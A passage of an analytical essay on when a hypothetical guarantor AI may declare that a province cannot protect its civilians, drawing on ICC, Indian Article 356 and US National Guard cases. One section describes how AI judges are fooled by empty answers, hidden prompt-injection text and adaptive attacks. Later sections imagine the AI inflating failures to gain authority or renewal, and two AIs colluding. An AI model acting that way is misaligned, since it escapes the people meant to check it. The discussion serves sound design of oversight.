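Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof (who has to prove a claim) from the standard of proof (how strongly they have to prove it). In the Gaddafi case, Libya and its opponents disagreed about both.

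Libya accepted that it had to prove it was investigating. But it argued that anyone who called the investigation a sham, or called Libya unable, should have to prove that to a very high standard, because courts should presume that states act in good faith. The Prosecutor wanted Libya to prove both points on the balance of probabilities (more likely true than not), since the state had better and often exclusive access to the information. Counsel for the victims made the same argument about access but wanted Libya to meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence.

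The judges put the burden of proof on Libya for both points, but softened this by adding that a debate about inability makes sense only once there are real doubts about the national proceedings. The ICC noted that the Statute sets no standard of proof for admissibility. The judges asked for evidence specific and probative enough to show "concrete and progressive steps", which describes the kind of evidence more clearly than the amount.

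A guarantor's mandate shouldn't leave that gap. The threshold formula can fill it, because each standard of proof implies a judgement about how bad one error is relative to the other. The balance of probabilities sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad. If the drafters think a missed failure is four times as bad as a needless intervention, they should write down 20% and defend it. People could then argue about the ratio openly, instead of discovering it from the guarantor's behaviour.

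If the burden of proof falls on whoever holds the information, the province should have to produce its duty rosters and orders, and the guarantor should have to prove whatever it alone knows. The guarantor should also have to prove the final point, that the province will fail, because it is asking for an exception to its own promise.

### A checklist for the two villages

On the first morning, a Monday, the guarantor gives notice at 08:00 and disables the militia's weapons for the two days that the police chief has asked for. The chief plans to send 600 officers and states in advance that 400 would be enough. He and the guarantor then write down the tasks:

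| Task | Deadline | Police evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 400 officers assemble | Monday 14:00 | Roll call by name | Count from the air |
| The convoy reaches the river | Monday 22:00 | Truck positions | Calls from people living on the road |
| Police hold both ends of the bridge | Tuesday 12:00 | Commander's report | Live video |
| Guards protect both villages | Wednesday 08:00 | Names of officers on duty | Calls with villagers |

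Every piece of evidence must have a time on it. A roll call from last month's exercise shows only that the force could assemble then, when officers were not being asked to confront old school friends. The last column matters because the police could get their own records wrong, by mistake or deliberately. Stating the minimum of 400 in advance prevents an argument at 14:01 about whether 430 is enough.

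The province supplies its records as each task falls due. If the province sends nothing, the guarantor may count the task as undone, unless it can see for itself that the police have done it. The guarantor must show the province any other evidence it relies on, with informants' names removed if necessary.

For a full finding, the guarantor must show at least an 80% chance that the villages will be without guards when the hold ends. The earlier threshold was 20% because it assumed people would die if the guarantor waited. While the hold works, waiting does little harm beyond the delay. If a missed failure is now a quarter as harmful as a wrongful finding, the formula gives 80%. If the hold starts to fail and the militia kills someone, the guarantor must recalculate, and the threshold drops.

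Suppose 430 officers assemble on time, but the convoy reaches the river at 01:00, three hours late. The aim is to protect the villages by Wednesday morning, so a missed deadline isn't a failure in itself. The guarantor revises its estimate of the chance of failure to 45% and tells the chief.

At noon on Tuesday the police still don't hold the bridge. Their commander has ordered a halt, and 150 officers have gone home. The video shows an empty bridge, and intercepted messages, which the guarantor shares with the chief, suggest that most of the remaining officers won't cross it. Together, these two fairly independent sources put the chance of failure at 85%. The guarantor can now find the province unable to protect the two villages. If the estimate had been 70%, the guarantor would have had to wait until Wednesday or until it had better evidence.

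The tasks also give people a way to check the guarantor. Before each deadline, it can record the probability that the task will succeed, in a sealed file if publishing it would help the militia, and everyone can later see whether the trucks arrived. If tasks to which it gives a 90% chance succeed only 60% of the time, reviewers know not to trust its 85% either. This works even when the guarantor later takes over, because many tasks fall due before then. A good record on trucks doesn't prove that the guarantor can forecast a massacre, but it is much better evidence than the guarantor's own assurance.

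Finally, the finding needs an expiry date. For monthly forecasts of conflict in small squares of territory, *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes six months as the best compromise between reliability and usefulness, and suggests that twelve months may be beyond what such models can reliably predict. A finding that depends on such a forecast should therefore expire within six months. The finding about the villages depends on which officers are willing to cross a bridge, and that could change overnight if the governor replaced their commander. It should expire on Friday, and the guarantor should need fresh evidence to renew it.

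## How a domain or an outsider can fake or cause failure

The governor could have staged the halt and the messages that led the guarantor to find his province unable to protect the two villages. If he wanted the guarantor to destroy a militia he feared, he only had to order the halt, send 150 officers home and have the others text each other that they were frightened.

A governor whose friends ran the militia might instead pretend to be able to act. He could send trucks towards the river and produce tidy roll calls to keep the guarantor out while the killing went on. Governments pretend to be able when they want to be left alone, and unable when they want to be rid of an enemy or an expensive task. An armed group may provoke real killings so that someone comes to its aid, and an outsider may cause a failure and then report it.

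### Sudan's courts for Darfur

From early 2003, Sudanese government forces and allied militias killed thousands of civilians in Darfur, in western Sudan, during a war against two rebel movements. The UN Security Council referred Darfur to the ICC in March 2005, and on 6 June the Prosecutor announced an investigation. The next day, Sudan's chief justice created the Special Criminal Court on the Events in Darfur. Sudanese authorities called the new court a "substitute" for the ICC, and the Ministry of Justice cited Article 17 to argue that the ICC had to stay out (Human Rights Watch, *Lack of Conviction*, 2006).

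Sudan kept improving the arrangements on paper. In September it added a prosecution office for crimes against humanity. By the end of the year the court could apply the laws of war and had permanent seats in three cities. Officials announced that it would try 160 people but did not make clear who they were.

A year after the court opened, Human Rights Watch could find only 13 cases. One concerned the theft and slaughter of 51 sheep. Only one involved a large attack on civilians. Militias had killed 28 people in the village of Tama, but the three defendants were accused of looting, not killing. The court sentenced two Military Intelligence privates to death for murdering a prisoner who had died after torture. It acquitted the local intelligence chief, the only officer of command rank it had charged.

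In December 2005 the justice minister promised that a case about another attack, which had killed more than 80 civilians, would reach court the following week. It still hadn't by June 2006. A Sudanese official told UN staff that the state governor was blocking it because he favoured "reconciliation" between the tribes. The Mail & Guardian's *Sudan accused of blocking peace efforts in Darfur* (2006) reports that a UN envoy also concluded in March 2006 that the court had prosecuted no suspected war criminals.

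Human Rights Watch rejected the explanation that Sudan's court was trying small cases because it was new, since the court's 2006 cases were no more serious than its earlier ones. It also doubted that the court could have handled a major case, so Sudan was probably faking both the willingness and the ability to try such cases.

The court did little to protect Sudan from the ICC, because a national case blocks an ICC case only if the two match. In 2007 ICC judges issued warrants for a government minister and for the militia leader known as Ali Kushayb, and the ICC convicted Kushayb in October 2025. But gathering the evidence on those 13 cases had taken a year, while a fake plan to retake a bridge has to survive scrutiny for only two days.

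### Uganda's referral of its own war

Uganda wanted the ICC to intervene. Its army had for years been fighting the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group under Joseph Kony that abducted children and massacred civilians in the north. Akhavan's *The Lord's Resistance Army Case* reports that Uganda referred "the situation concerning the Lord's Resistance Army" to the Prosecutor on 16 December 2003, the first referral by a member state. The Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, announced his investigation at a joint press conference with President Yoweri Museveni. Human Rights Watch (2004) welcomed the investigation but wanted it to cover all sides.

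Uganda told the ICC that it could not arrest the LRA's leaders, which was true because they had bases in southern Sudan. But Uganda's courts were working, so this was not inability in the sense of Article 17, and the ICC could not arrest the leaders either.

Uganda gained in other ways. *Self-Referring to the International Criminal Court* (2016) cites research by the legal scholars Sarah Nouwen and Wouter Werner, who describe the referral as part of Uganda's military strategy and a campaign to improve its reputation abroad. Sudan was supporting the LRA, and Uganda was unlikely to win a war to make it stop. Justice in Conflict's *Between Disdain and Dependency* (2017) argues that no leader has benefited more from an ICC intervention than Museveni, because the Court pursued only his enemies and so helped legitimise his government's militarism. The Coalition for the ICC's *Uganda* notes that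 both sides are suspected of war crimes but the cases have concerned only LRA members.

When the LRA commander Dominic Ongwen surrendered in January 2015, the Ugandan government quickly said that he should answer for his crimes in Uganda, Impunity Watch reported, but he went to The Hague. Uganda had created a war crimes division in its High Court in 2008, so its courts may have improved since the referral. Still, if a state offers to try a suspect once he is in custody, its main problem had been catching him.

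Supporters of self-referrals can answer that a court without police needs governments to let its investigators in. Moreno Ocampo told Uganda that he would treat the referral as covering everyone's crimes, and later said that he had started with the LRA because its crimes were graver. That may well have been true, but the pattern recurred. Ssenyonjo (2007) counts three self-referrals by the end of 2006, from Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. When Mali referred its own situation in 2012, it pointed to "various armed groups". According to *Self-Referring to the International Criminal Court*, this suggests that Mali had decided in advance who the criminals were.

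Uganda had no proceedings against the LRA's leaders, and inaction is enough to make a case admissible at the ICC. Uganda therefore did not have to lie much, or even prove that it was unable to prosecute them. A guarantor that followed the same rule would let a governor hand over an enemy by doing nothing.

### Provoking a massacre to bring help

Economists speak of moral hazard when protection against a loss makes the loss more likely. A driver with theft insurance may park on a worse street, or even arrange for someone to steal the car. In a 2008 article, the political scientist Alan Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, applied this idea to rebels who expect foreign help. His argument runs as follows:

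1. Most genocidal violence is a state's retaliation against a group after some of its members have rebelled. He cites a study in which the victims' group had challenged the state in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988.
2. Rebellion is usually too dangerous for weak groups, but the prospect of foreign help makes it look cheaper and more likely to succeed.
3. The help usually arrives too late, or is too weak, to prevent the retaliation.
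4. The prospect of help therefore causes some massacres that would not otherwise have happened.

Bosnia is Kuperman's example of recklessness. In early 1992 the leaders of Bosnia's Muslims twice accepted and then abandoned a European plan to divide the republic into ethnic cantons. They seceded from Yugoslavia although they expected Serb forces to attack and knew they could not defend themselves. According to his interviews with them, they counted on foreign recognition and then foreign help. About 100,000 people died in the war, and the 1995 peace agreement resembled the plan they had rejected.

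Kosovo is Kuperman's example of something closer to fraud. The province's Albanians suffered far more discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims, but resisted peacefully for most of the 1990s. In 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full rebellion. One of its commanders told Kuperman the rebels had known their attacks would have no military value. Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, said the KLA realised that "the more civilians were killed, the chances of international intervention became bigger". NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and Serb forces left Kosovo.

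The later cases are less clear. Kuperman (2019), in *Did the R2P Foster Violence in Libya?*, concludes that hope of intervention kept the 2011 uprising going when the rebels were close to defeat, but did not start it. On Sudan, Kuperman (2009), in *Darfur*, finds that the same hope made the rebellion larger and longer, though he could not completely rule out other explanations.

Critics object that a government can see the same signs of foreign help as the rebels. If both sides expect NATO to come, they argue, the government should offer better terms instead of starting a massacre, so the threat of intervention should change the settlement more than the chance of violence. Kuperman answers that the two sides may read the signs differently, or that the government may want to frighten other groups out of rebelling. Both explanations are plausible, but if misreading is the problem, a clearer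 threat might reduce the violence.

Other critics point out that moral hazard normally involves hidden behaviour. A car insurer cannot see where a customer parks, but NATO could see the KLA's attacks, and in confidential minutes it described the KLA as the main initiator of the violence. NATO could therefore have made its help depend on how the rebels behaved. Bílková argues in *Some Caution, Please* that the concept of moral hazard needs refining before it fits humanitarian intervention.

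The evidence for a general effect is also thin. Kuperman chose Bosnia and Kosovo to illustrate his theory, and he relied heavily on later interviews with leaders. He checked these against news reports and the accounts of political opponents, and the KLA's leaders had little reason to invent a story in which they endangered their own people. But he cites figures showing that in 1995, with foreign troops already deployed in several wars, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were fighting a substantial rebellion. The theory predicts that rebellions and mass atrocities would increase with the rise of the responsibility to protect, but Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams argued in 2012 that they had not. On Darfur, a review in African Arguments' *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* describes talk of armed intervention as a secondary reason why peace negotiations failed, and ranks the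 Sudanese government's obstinacy high among the causes.

Formal models suggest that the effect depends on how outsiders intervene. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* finds that interventions that indiscriminately make war less destructive also make conflict more likely. In the model in *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus 2013), a stronger commitment to stop atrocities reduces them overall if the intervener is fairly neutral and the people who order atrocities face other negative consequences. *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017) distinguishes two effects that a limited intervention in Syria would have had: strengthening the rebels and penalizing the regime for attacking civilians.

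Kuperman's account of Kosovo is convincing, but his general theory is much less so. It may still fit a guarantor AI better than it fits NATO. NATO could not be everywhere, so rebels had to gamble on its help. A guarantor that always came within the hour would be close to full insurance, so more groups might try to provoke an attack. Fewer people should die in each attack, because help would no longer arrive too late.

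### Failure caused from outside

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China, and blamed Chinese soldiers. Japan used the explosion to justify occupying Manchuria and argued that China was too disorderly to count as an organised state. A commission of the League of Nations rejected the claim of self-defence, but its report came out more than a year after the explosion, by which time Japan had installed a puppet government.

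Outsiders can also weaken a government without intending to. In September 1991 the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment, but Bosnia's government had few weapons and could not legally import more. The embargo was part of the reason the government was less able to protect its people, and the Council would later decide whether to send them help.

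In the province, a neighbouring government that wants the villages' land could bribe the 150 officers to go home, jam the police radios or forge the commander's order to halt. Sanctions could leave the trucks without fuel. Whether the resulting inability should count depends on what the guarantor would do in response. It should hold the militia back whoever stopped the police, because the villagers are in the same danger.

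Before taking the matter away from the province, however, the guarantor should clear the radio channels or replace the fuel, then give the police back the time they lost, provided the hold keeps the villagers safe. It should do the same if one of its own measures caused the delay. This would apply an idea from a 1927 dispute between Germany and Poland over a factory at Chorzów, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a party cannot rely on another's failure to meet an obligation if its own illegal act caused that failure.

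If the police still can't protect the villages, the guarantor can find the province unable. But it should name the outside cause in its finding, and nobody should later use the finding as evidence that the province's police are generally weak. The neighbour should gain nothing from the finding, including the land or a part in the settlement. If the neighbour's officials paid the police to stay away so that the massacre could continue, they took part in an atrocity, and the guarantor may need to make a separate finding about the neighbour.

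Lawful sanctions are a harder case. If the province was sanctioned for attacking its own people, its lack of fuel is partly its own fault. The villagers still need rescuing, so the guarantor could supply enough fuel for this one operation and leave the sanctions in place.

### When faking pays

Let *G* be what the faker gains if the guarantor reaches the false conclusion, *C* the cost of faking, *q* the chance of exposure and *P* the penalty. Faking pays when:

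*G* > *C* + *q* × *P*

Suppose the governor values the destruction of the militia at 100. Staging a halt costs him 10, the chance of exposure is 20%, and the penalty is 200. Faking then costs him 50 on average, so it pays. The table shows what different defences would change, with the penalty fixed at 200:

| Defence | *G* | *C* | *q* | *C* + *q* × *P* | Does faking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
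| None | 100 | 10 | 20% | 50 | Yes |
| Make faking harder | 100 | 50 | 20% | 90 | Yes |
| Make exposure likelier | 100 | 10 | 40% | 90 | Yes |
| Do both | 100 | 50 | 40% | 130 | No |
| Make the result less attractive | 40 | 10 | 20% | 50 | No |

The formula assumes that the governor keeps his gain even if the guarantor later exposes him, for example because it has already destroyed the militia's weapons. If the guarantor exposes him before it acts, he loses the gain too, and faking benefits him only when (1 − *q*) × *G* > *C* + *q* × *P*. With the figures in the first row, the chance of exposure needed to deter him falls from 45% to 30%. This is another reason to disable weapons temporarily before destroying them.

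Tests of performance work well against faked ability. Sudan could create a court by decree in a day, but to pass a test that required a genuine trial of a senior commander, it would have had to hold one. These tests are nearly useless against faked inability, because anyone can fail on purpose. To detect faked inability, the guarantor has to look at what the police could have done: how much fuel was in the depot, whether the same units had taken a defended bridge before, and who ordered the halt.

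**Unannounced inspections** are more likely to expose deception. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Similarly, a police chief who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow trucks the day before. **Independent sources** also help, but they may need protection. Human Rights Watch withheld the names of its sources on the Darfur trials because they risked arrest. If a guarantor withholds names too, the province will find its evidence harder to challenge.

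Raising the penalty instead would harm honest governors too. If the guarantor wrongly accuses 5% of the honest governors who ask for help, a penalty of 200 means an expected loss of 10 for each who asks, so some will ask too late or not at all. A higher penalty would also do little to deter a militia that already expects to be destroyed.

**Making the result unattractive** is often the better defence. Uganda would have gained less from its referral to the International Criminal Court if the referral had been certain to lead to charges against Ugandan soldiers too. Likewise, a governor who calls in the guarantor should expect it to stop his own forces if they attack civilians, and to leave ordinary policing to him.

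This is also the main defence against provocation, where the deaths are real and exposing the plan cannot undo them. Insurers often make customers bear part of each loss. Kuperman's 2008 article, *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, draws on economics for remedies of this kind, but in a massacre the villagers would bear the loss, and most of them never chose the rebellion. The article proposes that outsiders refuse to intervene on the rebels' behalf unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and spend much more on persuading states to address the grievances of peaceful groups. Kuperman admits that this could entrench illiberal governments.

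A guarantor could be more precise than a bombing campaign. It could protect the villagers while giving the rebels no territory, air cover or help with their political demands, which is close to the neutrality in Kydd and Straus's model. But it would also give no help to a peaceful minority under a harsh government, because ordinary oppression is outside its mandate. Kosovo's Albanians resisted peacefully for years while foreign governments paid them little attention, and the KLA concluded that violence would work better. Other institutions would have to reward peaceful movements.

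**Treating unwillingness and inability separately** further reduces the gain from faking failure. If a province claims to be unable to act, the guarantor sends trucks, pilots and observers instead of destroying the militia for the governor. If the police then have everything they asked for and still stop at the bridge, lack of means no longer explains their failure. An unwilling government could use the help to buy time, so the guarantor should keep the militia away from the villages until it knows whether the government is unwilling or unable.

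### When the assessor is an AI

An AI assessor could check far more evidence than people can. It could compare every case before a court like Sudan's with every attack on a village in days instead of a year, which would increase *q*. But other AI systems can cheaply produce false duty rosters, voices and videos, which reduces *C*. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's generator Sora as AI-generated about 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the chatbot, after the watermark was removed.

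A faker can also write evidence to sway a model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues asked language models to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. Some models often accepted an "answer" that was only a colon, or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI reviewers to give only praise. A police report could contain the same kind of text.

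Developers can fix known tricks. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of empty answers, and it became much harder to fool with them. But in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against manipulated inputs. Most of the defences had stopped almost every attack in their original tests, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

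Models have improved a great deal since these tests, and a guarantor would be much more capable than the systems tested, so it would probably not accept a colon as proof of a claim. The last result is still worrying, because a government with a copy of the guarantor, or a similar model, could try thousands of versions of a report until one fooled it. That version would probably fool a second copy of the guarantor too.

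The guarantor should therefore rely as little as possible on files that the province prepares. It can count the trucks with its own cameras. If it has to use police video, it can ask the commander, without warning, to have the third truck flash its headlights twice, which a recording made earlier will not show. A fast enough video generator might fake the flashes, so the guarantor should also compare the video with what people along the road can see. For written reports, one system could extract only names, times and places, and a second could judge those without reading the original text, so that instructions hidden in the text would be less likely to reach the second system.

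Keeping these checks secret conflicts with the province's need to know what would make the guarantor step in. The guarantor can publish the standard, such as 400 officers at the river by 22:00, and keep the check unpredictable by choosing at random which truck has to flash its lights.

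## Who makes the finding, and what keeps the guarantor from overusing it

A governor may lie about what his police can do, but the body that judges them may also declare failures that haven't happened if it gains power from each one. India's national governments did this for decades, under a constitutional clause much like the guarantor's mandate.

### India's failure clause

Article 356 of India's constitution applies when a state's government "cannot be carried on" in the way the constitution requires. In that case the president may take over the state's executive powers and hand its legislature's powers to the national parliament. Indians call this President's Rule, but the president acts on the advice of the prime minister and cabinet, so in practice the national government decides. It usually relies on a report from the state's governor, whom it appoints. The takeover lapses after two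 months unless both houses of parliament approve it, and parliament can extend it to a maximum of three years.

The constitution's drafters expected Article 356 to remain a "dead letter". Sharma (2024), in *Modi’s Nehru Jacket*, counts 121 uses between 1950 and 2024. Home Ministry figures in Factly's *How many times is the President’s Rule imposed so far?* show 20 uses up to 1970 and 63 in the next two decades. The most in one year was 12 states in 1977, when the Janata alliance took national office from Indira Gandhi's Congress party. It was used in nine states in 1980, the year Gandhi returned to power.

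Many of the state governments dismissed in those two years still had majorities in their assemblies. The new national governments argued that a party which had just lost a national election no longer represented the voters in its states. That may have been a reason to hold state elections, but it had nothing to do with whether the states could be governed.

A constitutional review commission found that President's Rule had been warranted, and even inevitable, in a fairly large number of cases, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2002), India's upper house of parliament. Defections sometimes left nobody able to form a majority in a state. But a Supreme Court judge wrote in 1994 that almost all of the more than 90 uses until then had been against governments run by opposition parties. Incapacity alone is unlikely to explain that, since state governments run by the national ruling party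 presumably failed too.

Sharma blames misuse of the clause on national governments dominated by one party and one leader. The Quint (2016) compared prime ministers by time in office and found that shorter, less secure governments were more prone to misuse it. Janata matched Gandhi's total in about a quarter of the time. Both kinds of government had the power to make a finding and could gain from making one.

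### The *Bommai* judgment

S. R. Bommai was chief minister of the state of Karnataka. In April 1989 about twenty legislators wrote to the governor that they no longer supported him. Seven of them soon wrote again, saying that someone had misled them into signing. Bommai's cabinet called the assembly for a vote of confidence on 27 April, and he offered to hold it earlier. The governor reported that Bommai had lost his majority, and the national government dismissed him on 21 April, before the assembly could vote.

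Until then, Indian courts had mostly treated such decisions as political and left them alone. Nine judges changed this in the Supreme Court of India's *S.R. Bommai and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* (1994). They wrote several opinions. Justice P. B. Sawant's sets out these limits:

- Courts can check whether the national government had relevant material from which a reasonable person could conclude that the state could not be governed constitutionally. They cannot reweigh whether the material was sufficient.
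- "Cannot" means an impasse. A problem that someone can remedy does not justify a takeover.
- Once a challenger has made a plausible case, the national government must produce its material, because nobody else has it.
- The national government may suspend a state assembly but not dissolve it until both houses of parliament have approved the takeover.
- A court can reinstate the dismissed government and assembly, even if parliament approved the takeover, and can stop new elections while it decides.

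Sawant wrote that the governor of Karnataka had not even interviewed the legislators and should have waited for the confidence vote. Such a vote takes little effort, is public, and settles the point in dispute. A guarantor will often have a similar test. If it is holding the militia back and the police are due at the bridge in six hours, it should wait to see whether the police cross.

The judgment came five years after the dismissal. Karnataka had elected a new assembly in 1989, so the ruling in Bommai's favor did not restore his government. The judges also upheld the dismissal of three state governments run by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), now India's ruling party. Those governments had been dismissed after a crowd destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya, in a fourth state. The judges thought the material was relevant because it cast doubt on the governments' commitment to secularism, which the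 constitution requires. When judges ask only whether there was relevant material, a fairly weak case can pass.

President's Rule did become rarer. Factly's figures imply about three uses a year between 1971 and 1990 and about one a year from 1993 to 2010. *Bommai* probably contributed to the decline, but Sharma points out that national governments in this period depended on regional parties and could hardly risk dismissing those parties' state governments. The courts and the coalitions restrained the government at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

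Two later cases, both from 2016, show what the courts could and couldn't do. The Supreme Court in effect reinstated the government of Arunachal Pradesh, which Sharma calls the first reinstatement of its kind since independence. In Uttarakhand, the national government imposed President's Rule the day before a confidence vote. The state's High Court restored the chief minister, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling within a day. Sharma treats the suspension as a retreat from *Bommai*, but the Court then ordered the vote to go ahead, and the chief minister won it and returned to office about six weeks late.

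In Jammu and Kashmir, the government used a temporary takeover to make a permanent change. President's Rule began there in December 2018, after the BJP left the governing coalition, and parliament took on the state legislature's powers. In August 2019, while President's Rule was still in force, the national government ended the state's special autonomy and parliament split the state into two territories under central control. The Supreme Court later declined to require that every step taken during President's Rule serve the purpose of the takeover. A guarantor that took charge of the two villages could redraw the province's borders if its powers were read in a similar way.

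### Manipur: a finding that came late

Ethnic violence broke out in the north-eastern state of Manipur in May 2023, when the BJP governed both the state and the country. In 2024, Sharma listed Manipur among the crises in which the national government had not used Article 356 against its own party. The government imposed President's Rule only on 13 February 2025, 21 months after the violence began and after the chief minister had resigned.

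This time it suspended the assembly instead of dissolving it, so the state could return to elected government without a new election. The state did so on 4 February 2026, under another BJP chief minister, according to News On AIR's *BJP MLA- Yumnam Khemchand Singh sworn in as Chief Minister of Manipur* (2026). *Bommai*'s distinction between suspending and dissolving an assembly worked well here.

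Central control did not bring peace, though. DW put the toll at about 260 dead and more than 60,000 displaced when President's Rule ended. In September 2026 the state government counted 306 dead and 49 missing, according to Amar Ujala's *तीन साल बाद भी ताजा है जख्म* (2026). *Manipur at the crossroads* (Mazumdar, 2026) reports that thousands of people were still displaced in June. A finding of failure doesn't guarantee that the higher authority will do better, although nobody can know how Manipur would have fared without central control.

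India's national governments have made wrongful findings against states run by their opponents, and one was slow to make a finding against its allies in Manipur. *Bommai* allows a dismissed chief minister to challenge a wrongful finding in court, but it gives villagers under attack no comparable way to make the government decide whether their state has failed. A guarantor's mandate should give people in danger the right to demand a decision, with reasons, within hours.

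### "Unable with the regular forces"

A United States statute lets the president take command of the National Guard, part-time soldiers who normally serve under state governors, if he is "unable" to enforce federal law "with the regular forces". Just Security notes that President Donald Trump relied on the statute in California, Oregon and Illinois in 2025, and that all three states sued.

In Illinois the government's evidence concerned an immigration processing centre in Broadview, near Chicago. As the Supreme Court of the United States (2025) recounts, it described frequent and sometimes violent protests that damaged property, threatened officers and greatly impeded enforcement. On 4 October Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and soldiers from the Texas Guard followed the next day.

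The government's lawyers argued first that courts have no role in deciding whether a president is "unable", according to SCOTUSblog. No court accepted this in these cases, but some judges deferred to the president much more than others. In June an appeals court reviewing the Los Angeles deployment asked little more than whether the president had made an honest judgement with some basis in fact, and sided with him. In October a trial judge in Oregon found his account of events in Portland "untethered to the facts".

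The trial judge in Illinois, April Perry, blocked the deployment five days after the call-up. The appeals court gave the president considerable deference but still found "insufficient evidence" that protests had significantly impeded federal officers. It noted that the Broadview centre had stayed open and that the government was publicly calling its immigration operation a success. The judges could see that these facts cast doubt on a claim of inability without secret intelligence or expertise in policing.

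On 23 December the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to let the deployment go ahead for now, mostly without addressing the facts. The majority held that "regular forces" probably means the professional military, not, as the government argued, civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, a president must first have legal authority to use soldiers to enforce the law, and must then be unable to enforce it even with them. The government had identified no such authority in Illinois. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the deployment could be refused simply because the president had made no finding about the military, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Trump v. Illinois*. The ruling is preliminary, and its reading of the statute is tentative.

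The guarantor's mandate would raise the same question of whose forces count. The province may be unable to retake the bridge with the officers who reported for duty, but able to with its reservists or with soldiers a neighbour has offered. Judges could settle this question years before any massacre, because interpreting the rule requires no forecast. If nobody settles it in advance, the guarantor can choose the narrowest definition of the province's forces when it wants to act.

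The courts also separated preparation from action. *Supreme Court Blocks A National Guard Deployment To Illinois* (2025) explains that the Guard could stay under federal command while the case continued but could not deploy. A guarantor could likewise move machines into position while someone else decides whether it may deploy them.

After the ruling, Trump withdrew the troops but promised to return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form". Just Security describes two routes the ruling left open, the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent presidential power, though it argues that the Court's reasoning makes both harder to use. If the guarantor had a second, looser ground for entering a province, such as a general duty to keep order, a strict rule about when institutions have failed would do little to restrain it.

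### Who should decide?

The body that makes the finding has to be fast and well informed, and it should have nothing to gain from the answer. No single candidate is good on all three counts.

| Who makes the finding | Fast enough? | Informed enough? | Disinterested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantor alone | Yes | Yes | No, since each finding gives it more authority |
| A human court | Days at best | Only as far as the parties show it evidence | Usually, if the judges are independent |
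| A panel of other domains | Hours, if members are always on call | Depends heavily on the guarantor | Often not, since members have allies and rivals |
| A separate AI | Yes | Yes, if it has its own sources | Possibly, but this is hard to verify |
| A double key: one body finds failure, another acts | As fast as the slower body | Yes, if at least one body has good sources | More than the guarantor alone, if neither controls the other |

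Letting **the guarantor alone** make the finding would repeat the Indian arrangement, in which the national government decides that a state has failed and then runs it. Even if the guarantor had no party interests, its developers could have trained it to value preventing deaths so highly that it treats every doubtful case as a failure, with much the same effect on the provinces.

A human court is probably better at interpreting the mandate and reviewing past findings than at making new ones. Perry's five days were quick for a court, but the militia could have emptied both villages in that time.

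The members of a panel of domains know what it is like to govern, and each has a reason for restraint because it could be the subject of the next finding. That worry may also lead them to vote against every finding, however many people are dying. A neighbour that wants the villages' land would vote for the finding. Choosing members by lot and excluding neighbours and close allies would help, but the remaining members would know less about the province.

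A separate AI is the only alternative that could make the finding as quickly as the guarantor. It would need its own cameras and informants. A different developer should build it, and it should have no machines it could use to intervene. Even then, two AI systems trained on similar data could share a blind spot, or cooperate in ways that people don't notice.

**A double key** protects a domain only if the two keyholders have different interests. Article 356 has something like a double key, since parliament must approve a state takeover after the cabinet imposes it. But the cabinet usually controls a majority in parliament, and Sharma finds that under Nehru parliament approved and extended takeovers mostly without debate or criticism. State governors could have supplied an independent view, but they owed their jobs to the national government. The guarantor should therefore have no part in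 choosing, training or paying for whoever holds the other key.

Requiring a second body to agree also prevents some justified interventions, which is a serious harm during a massacre. Suppose each body independently fails to recognise 10% of real failures. If both must agree, they will act on only 81% of real failures (0.9 × 0.9) and miss the other 19%.

A holding measure limits harm and gives slower bodies time to take part. On the first morning in the province, the guarantor could start the hold alone, because the villagers could not wait for a vote. The separate AI would have to confirm the grounds within an hour. If it disagreed, the hold would end. If it gave no answer because its connection had failed, the hold would continue until a human duty judge ruled the same day.

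The separate AI would make a full finding and publish its evidence, but the finding should take effect only if a panel of people approves it before the two-day hold ends. The guarantor would carry out whatever the panel approved but could not make the finding itself. Until the panel approved it, the guarantor would take no irreversible steps, just as Sawant's opinion bars the government from dissolving an assembly before parliament votes. A court could later review the finding and return control to the province.

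This arrangement is an inference from the legal record, and nobody has tried it. It is weakest against a virus, because two days may be too long and a laboratory's work may be impossible to pause. In those cases the mandate would have to let the two AI systems act together and have people review the decision afterwards, which would be a real loss of human control.

### Rost's argument that the checks fail together

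Rost offers a general reason to doubt that any such arrangement would restrain a superintelligence. The argument concerns "bounded superintelligent authority", which has to meet five conditions:

1. An AI far more capable than any human institution, across a broad range of the tasks of government, holds a defined role.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified field, such as monitoring existential risks.
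3. Lower institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The role needs periodic reauthorisation.

A guarantor AI fits the first three conditions closely, and its mandate could add the other two. The fifth could backfire, though, if The Quint is right that insecure governments misused Article 356 more. A guarantor facing a vote on its renewal might find more failures than there are, to show that people still need it.

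Rost then tests this kind of authority on six dimensions, and failing any one is enough to make a proposal inadequate:

- **Legitimacy:** whether people have good reason to accept its authority.
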